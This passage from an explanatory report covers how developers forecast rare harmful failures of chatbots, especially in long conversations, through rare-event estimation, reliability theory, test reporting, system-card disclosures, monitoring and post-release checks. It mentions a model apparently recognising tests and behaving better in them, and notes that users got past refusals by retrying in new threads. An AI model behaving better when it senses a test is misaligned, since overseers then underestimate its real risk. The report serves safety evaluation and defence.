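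Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and tested older Claude models. In most experiments, the behaviour they looked for was the model writing one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate that sentence's probability directly from the model without sampling thousands of replies.

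Forecasts based on tests of 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. A smaller experiment that sampled full replies also gave good forecasts.

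A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a company that a serious failure is coming, but if it predicts 20 cases a week, the real number could be anywhere from two to 200. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users whose habits change. They warn that forecasts from only ten values depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

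All of the tests used single queries, so the study gives no direct evidence about long conversations. The method would probably fail for the imaginary assistant if it were applied to a natural mix of lengths. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about two with more than 50 turns, and the ten highest scores would come mostly from short ones. The line would then describe the risk in short conversations, where the failure does not occur.

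A more promising use would be to collect 1,000 long prefixes and generate many replies to each, because each prefix can be treated as one long query. At 100 replies per prefix, this takes 100,000 replies. As usual with replay, it would forecast only the next reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model.

### Making rare failures common

Other methods steer the model or the search towards failure, then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity, as described earlier, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 replies. They also showed why a single run of a test is weak evidence. When the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness,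 74 percent produced at least one.

They then used estimates from some of their reworded requests to reliably predict the highest risk in a larger set of unseen ones. All the requests came from the same benchmark and rewording process, so the test did not involve a change in users.

The method requires the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack, and a grader that recognises the failure. The experiments used single requests and models that do not reason before replying. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations, in which a simulated user responds to the altered model and the correction is the product of the probability ratios for all the replies. They did not test this extension, and the earlier example of 50 replies shows how extreme such a product can become.

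Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for weights. Their method, RareTrap, sends prompts to a model, keeps those that produced the most severe responses, and generates variations of them. It repeats this until enough responses reach the chosen level of severity. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and a fifth of the last set reaches the target, the estimated probability is

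0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. The prompts are not user messages but strings of tokens that the method derives from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the results can be used to compare models, but do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

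RareTrap also needs a score that rises before the failure. Reply length is an ideal score. In a long conversation, growing agreement with a user's false belief might work too. If a failure came with no earlier signs, there would be no rising score to guide the search.

The weighted sampling method of Liu and colleagues is less prone to bias. Its estimate is correct on average whatever signal testers use to choose which partial replies to continue, though a poor signal wastes effort. Liu and colleagues tested the method only within single replies to a fixed prompt.

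The best method also depends on whether underestimating or overestimating the risk would do more harm. In experiments with very small models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that the ranking of two methods changed when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates. One method tended to overestimate how likely rare events were, which makes a forecast less accurate but may help when searching for catastrophic failures.

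### The limits of testing alone

Engineers who build safety-critical software have faced the same problem for decades. Some aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far testing could show that software meets such a requirement.

They considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

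t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50 percent. To have the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

For the imaginary assistant, we can count conversations instead of hours. After 3,000 test conversations from the longest class without the failure, the chance that next week's 20,000 long conversations will all be free of it is 3,000 ÷ 23,000, or 13 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take 180,000 test conversations without the failure, or 18 million turns.

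An observer with good reasons for optimism could be more confident, but when the test is short compared with the claim, nearly all of that confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test began.

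A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last four models had no serious failures in long conversations, the expected chance that the next one will also have none is five in six. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

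Fixing failures as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need to see the system run without failure for a further period before they can trust the fix. This is a serious problem for language models because retraining to correct one behaviour can change many others.

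Chatbot companies have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of test conversations in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible for some systems. They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit to what testing can show. They argued that as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the grader is right.

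Those doubts soon limit how much a company can learn from more simulated conversations. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its assistant has the 1-in-1,000 failure, and a 10 percent chance that its simulated users would never write the kind of message that triggers it. After 3,000 clean conversations, the chance that the failure exists falls to about 13 percent, but even an unlimited number would only lower it to about 9 percent. To get below that, the company has to improve the simulated users or test with real ones.

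## Deciding on release and checking the forecast afterwards

After the tests, a company has to decide whether to release the model. A statement such as "we found no serious problems in multi-turn testing" doesn't help much with that decision, because it could describe 10 conversations of 3 turns each or 10,000 conversations of 300 turns each.

### What a test report should contain

The example below is for a new version of the imaginary assistant, and all its results are invented. Testers used about 300,000 turns, half on the best plan for estimating the overall failure rate and half on the best plan for estimating total harm.

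| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure counted | Dangerous medical advice in any reply |
| Profile assumed | 10 million conversations a week, with lengths, persistence and hostility as in last month's logs |
| Source of the conversations | Simulated users, each modelled on a different account; the new version wrote every reply |
| Longest conversation | 300 turns; 75 conversations reached turn 200 and 10 reached turn 300 |
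| Grader | People confirmed every flag; the grader catches about 90% of known failures, and the figures do not correct for the rest |
| Forecast | 4,600 failures a week (95% interval 3,000 to 6,200) |
| Worst-case search | An expert needed 40 hours to find a working attack |
| Not tested | Conversations past 300 turns, memory from earlier chats, attached files, languages other than English |

| Length class | Share of real conversations | Conversations tested | Failures found | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit |
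| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 59% | 28,700 | 3 | 0.010% | 0.027% |
| 2 to 10 turns | 37.3% | 23,400 | 12 | 0.051% | 0.083% |
| 11 to 50 turns | 3.5% | 2,400 | 10 | 0.42% | 0.71% |
| More than 50 turns | 0.2% | 1,530 | 46 | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The longest length tested means little without the number of conversations that reached it. If 75 test conversations reached turn 200 and none failed after that point, the upper limit on the later failure rate is about 4 percent. If real users who pass turn 50 have a 98 percent chance of continuing after each turn, nearly 1,000 conversations a week reach turn 200, so the tests cannot rule out about 40 late failures a week. About 130 conversations a week reach turn 300, and the tests provide no evidence about what happens after that.

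The company should decide how many failures it will accept before it sees the results. If it had set a maximum of 800 a week in the longest class, the new version would not pass. The upper limit of 3.8 percent comes to about 770 failures a week, but the grader misses a tenth of failures, and correcting for that raises the upper limit to about 850.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model. The user is realistic but adversarial and adapts to the model's replies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

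OpenAI's description of these tests omits the number of turns and conversations. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which is hard to interpret without the number of turns. If 99 percent of messages comply and failures are independent, 5 percent of five-turn conversations and 39 percent of fifty-turn conversations contain a violation. As with GPT-5.1, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

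The card's multi-turn jailbreak test uses attackers that change strategy in response to the model's answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a given number of attempts, so the results show how safety changes as that number grows. This is a good measure for a worst-case search, but an attempt can last several turns, and the number of attempts doesn't show how the model behaves late in one conversation.

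The card's test of coding agents is the closest it comes to an operational profile. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex. The model received about 53 percent fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the agent differently.

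Other OpenAI cards vary in what they include. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), an October update, has sections on both multi-turn jailbreaks and simulated mental health conversations. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on the mental health conversations but no separate one on multi-turn jailbreaks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the seven headline safety points in the November card for GPT-6.2, none of which concerns conversation length.

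Anthropic summarises its multi-turn results by comparing models. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences. Its card for Claude Opus 5 describes multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8, although responses were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable where the aim was to reduce harm. Such comparisons can reveal a decline between versions, but a company can't calculate a number of failures from "about as well".

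Anthropic's cards show why testers need to run the complete product, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation). Safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved how both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests over one or several turns. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt.

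Tests published in August 2026 by Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, suggest that the product does not always make such a difference. Transluce examined how 77 model variants respond to simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the chatbot apps were not generally safer than the same models without the app. Anthropic's results are mostly about harmful requests and Transluce's are about people in crisis, so both findings could be right.

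Transluce also discloses more about its sample. It ran over 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users and published the transcripts, user descriptions and grading instructions. The conversations contain a million messages in total, which is about ten turns per conversation, and there are about 650 conversations per variant. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The improvement is large, but ten turns is far below the average of 41 in the logs of the 19 harmed users. Many of the simulated users are also deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages are not forecasts of rates in real use.

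*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes another useful format, an "AI Nutrition Label" that links each overall score to the individual measures and transcripts behind it. The benchmark has 48,540 simulated conversations across ten models and 809 measures, or six per measure for each model. If a failure appeared in none of the six, its true rate could still be as high as 39 percent. A label for long conversations would therefore need to show the sample size as prominently as the score.

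### When long conversations remain untested

A company that has not tested long conversations can release the model to a few users first, monitor whole conversations, or limit their length.

Staged release is already common for other reasons. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). Trusted partners are unlikely to include many lonely or hostile users, and a few days is too short to observe conversations that people return to over weeks.

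A random 1 percent of accounts would be more informative. For the imaginary assistant, a week of their traffic would include about 200 conversations of more than 50 turns. A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 such conversations would have only an 18 percent chance of appearing. The first stage can therefore reveal a large increase in failures, but a week without failures is not evidence that rare ones are absent.

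Monitoring covers every user, but a larger share of its flags are correct when it concentrates on long conversations. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good conversations. Across all the assistant's traffic, it would raise about 4,000 correct flags and 10,000 false ones a week. In the longest class of conversations alone, it would raise 540 correct flags and about 20 false ones a week. These figures are optimistic if the monitor does worse on long transcripts, as graders often do.

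The company also has to decide what to do after a monitor flags a conversation. When OpenAI detects plans to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. The monitor that OpenAI added after pausing its long-running model can halt a session and let the user decide whether to continue. Leaving that decision to the user makes sense for a programmer supervising an agent, but not for someone who has delusions or is trying to get weapons advice. OpenAI also reports that monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour has a significant computing cost.

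A length limit keeps each conversation within the tested range. In February 2023, after its Bing chatbot gave strange and hostile replies in long chats, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day. Microsoft said that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. Within days it raised the limit to six turns per chat, and later raised it further.

For the imaginary assistant, a ten-turn limit would interrupt 370,000 conversations a week, while a 50-turn limit would interrupt 20,000. The benefit of a limit depends on whether the risk of failure per turn rises as a conversation gets longer. If every turn carried the same risk and users continued in a new chat, a limit would prevent no failures. The assumed failure rates work out to 0.03 percent per turn in the longest class of conversations and 0.02 percent in the class below it. If a 50-turn limit lowered the rate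 for the 2 million turns in the longest class to 0.02 percent, failures in those conversations would drop from 600 to 400 a week.

There is little public evidence on how limits, resets or reminders to take a break affect real users. Some benchmark results suggest that resets can help. In FronTalk, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet built better web pages late in a conversation when it could see less of the history. But resets can also help hostile users. In WildChat's logs, retries that included a new thread got past a refusal far more often than retries confined to the original thread. A reset also loses much of its benefit if the user pastes the old conversation into the new chat.

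ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use. OpenAI lists this as a safeguard but gives no figures on its effect. A company could measure the effect by showing the reminder to a random half of users and comparing failures per user over the next month. Failures per conversation would be a misleading measure for a length limit or reset. If a limit split 20,000 conversations into 40,000 and the same 600 failures occurred in separate conversations, the rate would fall from 3 to 1.5 percent.

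### Repeating the measurement on real traffic

After release, the company should run the same graders, with the same instructions, on real conversations. A new grader could change the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. If the company must replace a grader, it can also run the new one on the old test transcripts.

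Many of the long conversations in the first few weeks after the release began before it, so the old version wrote the early replies and the new version wrote the later ones. These conversations are a fair check on a forecast from replayed prefixes. To check a forecast from tests in which the new version wrote every reply, the company should use only conversations that began after the release, and give them about 30 days to develop.

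Williams and colleagues check three things after a release: whether an audit of real traffic finds an important failure that nobody was tracking, whether each known failure became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 84 percent of the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 60 comparisons. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast that only got their order roughly right would also have a high correlation.

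To measure the size of an error, they divide the larger rate by the smaller:

error factor = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

The factor between the forecast and the true rate would be infinite if the forecast were zero, so each rate of K failures in N replies is first replaced with (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). The factor is the same whether the forecast is half the true rate or double it, so a company should also record the direction of the error, because forecasting too few failures is usually more dangerous than forecasting too many.

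The next table compares the specimen forecast with an invented week after release.

| Length class | Forecast conversations | Actual conversations | Forecast failures | Actual failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 5,900,000 | 5,900,000 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 to 10 turns | 3,730,000 | 3,710,000 | 1,910 | 1,900 |
| 11 to 50 turns | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| More than 50 turns | 20,000 | 40,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
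| All | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 4,590 | 5,580 |

The total is within the forecast's 95 percent interval of 3,000 to 6,200, but failures in the longest class are 2.7 times the forecast. A company that checked only the total would miss this.

### Changes in the model and changes in use

Part of the increase comes from the doubling in the number of long conversations. At the forecast failure rate of 3 percent, the extra 20,000 would add 600 failures. The failure rate also rose to 4 percent, which adds 400 more across all 40,000. Calculating the two effects in the opposite order gives 200 for the higher rate and 800 for the extra conversations. The results differ because the two changes multiply, so the company should state which order it used.

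The higher rate doesn't prove that the model is worse than the tests suggested, because the new long conversations may come from different users or cover harder subjects. To check, the company can replay prefixes from before and after the release with the same model. If the model fails more often on the newer prefixes, the conversations have changed. The company can also replay the newer prefixes with the old version to see whether it would have failed as often.

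The testing software can also cause forecast errors. A company can check for this as Williams and colleagues did, by having the released model regenerate replies in its own real conversations. They warn that errors from the simulation and from the choice of conversations can partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

Another possible cause is that the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the card's headline points quoted by Mowshowitz. If simulated conversations are easy to recognise, the forecast may be too low even when the profile is right.

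Failure rates also vary while the same model remains in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much each kind of misbehaviour varied within a deployment with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment, but for the kinds that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger.

A company that compares the week before a release with the week after could therefore easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Users did not necessarily cause the variation, because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. Failure counts also vary by chance. If a company grades 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's longest conversations every week and the true failure rate stays at 3 percent, the number of failures will typically range from 19 to 41.

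The best way to isolate the model's effect is to run the old and new versions in the same weeks and assign users to them at random, so that the same news events, holidays and jailbreak trends affect both. The logs must record the exact version, because a product name may not identify it. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the July versions under the same names.

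### When to rebuild the profile

Williams and colleagues list several things that can change how people use a model: new applications, world events, new tools and connections to other services, seasonal habits, and privacy changes that affect which conversations a company may study. They suggest that forecasts based on recent conversations may be better than those based on a long historical window, though a short window can miss seasonal patterns.

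For the imaginary assistant, a company could use triggers like these. The thresholds are matters of judgment.

| Change | Trigger | What to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer conversations | The share past 50 turns rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, or 200 a week reach turn 300 | Length classes and the longest tests |
| Memory across chats | Before the feature launches | Tests whose simulated users have a history |
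| New tools or agents | Before launch | A profile based on steps or working time |
| New refusal rules | Before the change, and again a month later | Shares of persistent and hostile users |
| New privacy settings | When the set of usable logs changes | A comparison of those logs with total traffic |
| Poor forecast | Any length class is wrong by more than a factor of two | The search for a cause, before the next forecast |

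Product changes can follow a release quickly. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, "always-on agents" that run on the same model. Testers would learn very little about these agents from a profile of ChatGPT conversations. After both GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks declined, OpenAI also adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Changing refusal rules can alter conversation lengths as well as failure rates.

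Changes in conversation length are much easier to detect than changes in the number of failures. If the number of conversations past 50 turns rose by 5 percent, from 20,000 to 21,000 a week, the rise would be far larger than chance would produce. A 5 percent rise in failures in those conversations, from 600 to 630, would be well within normal variation, even if the company graded every conversation perfectly.
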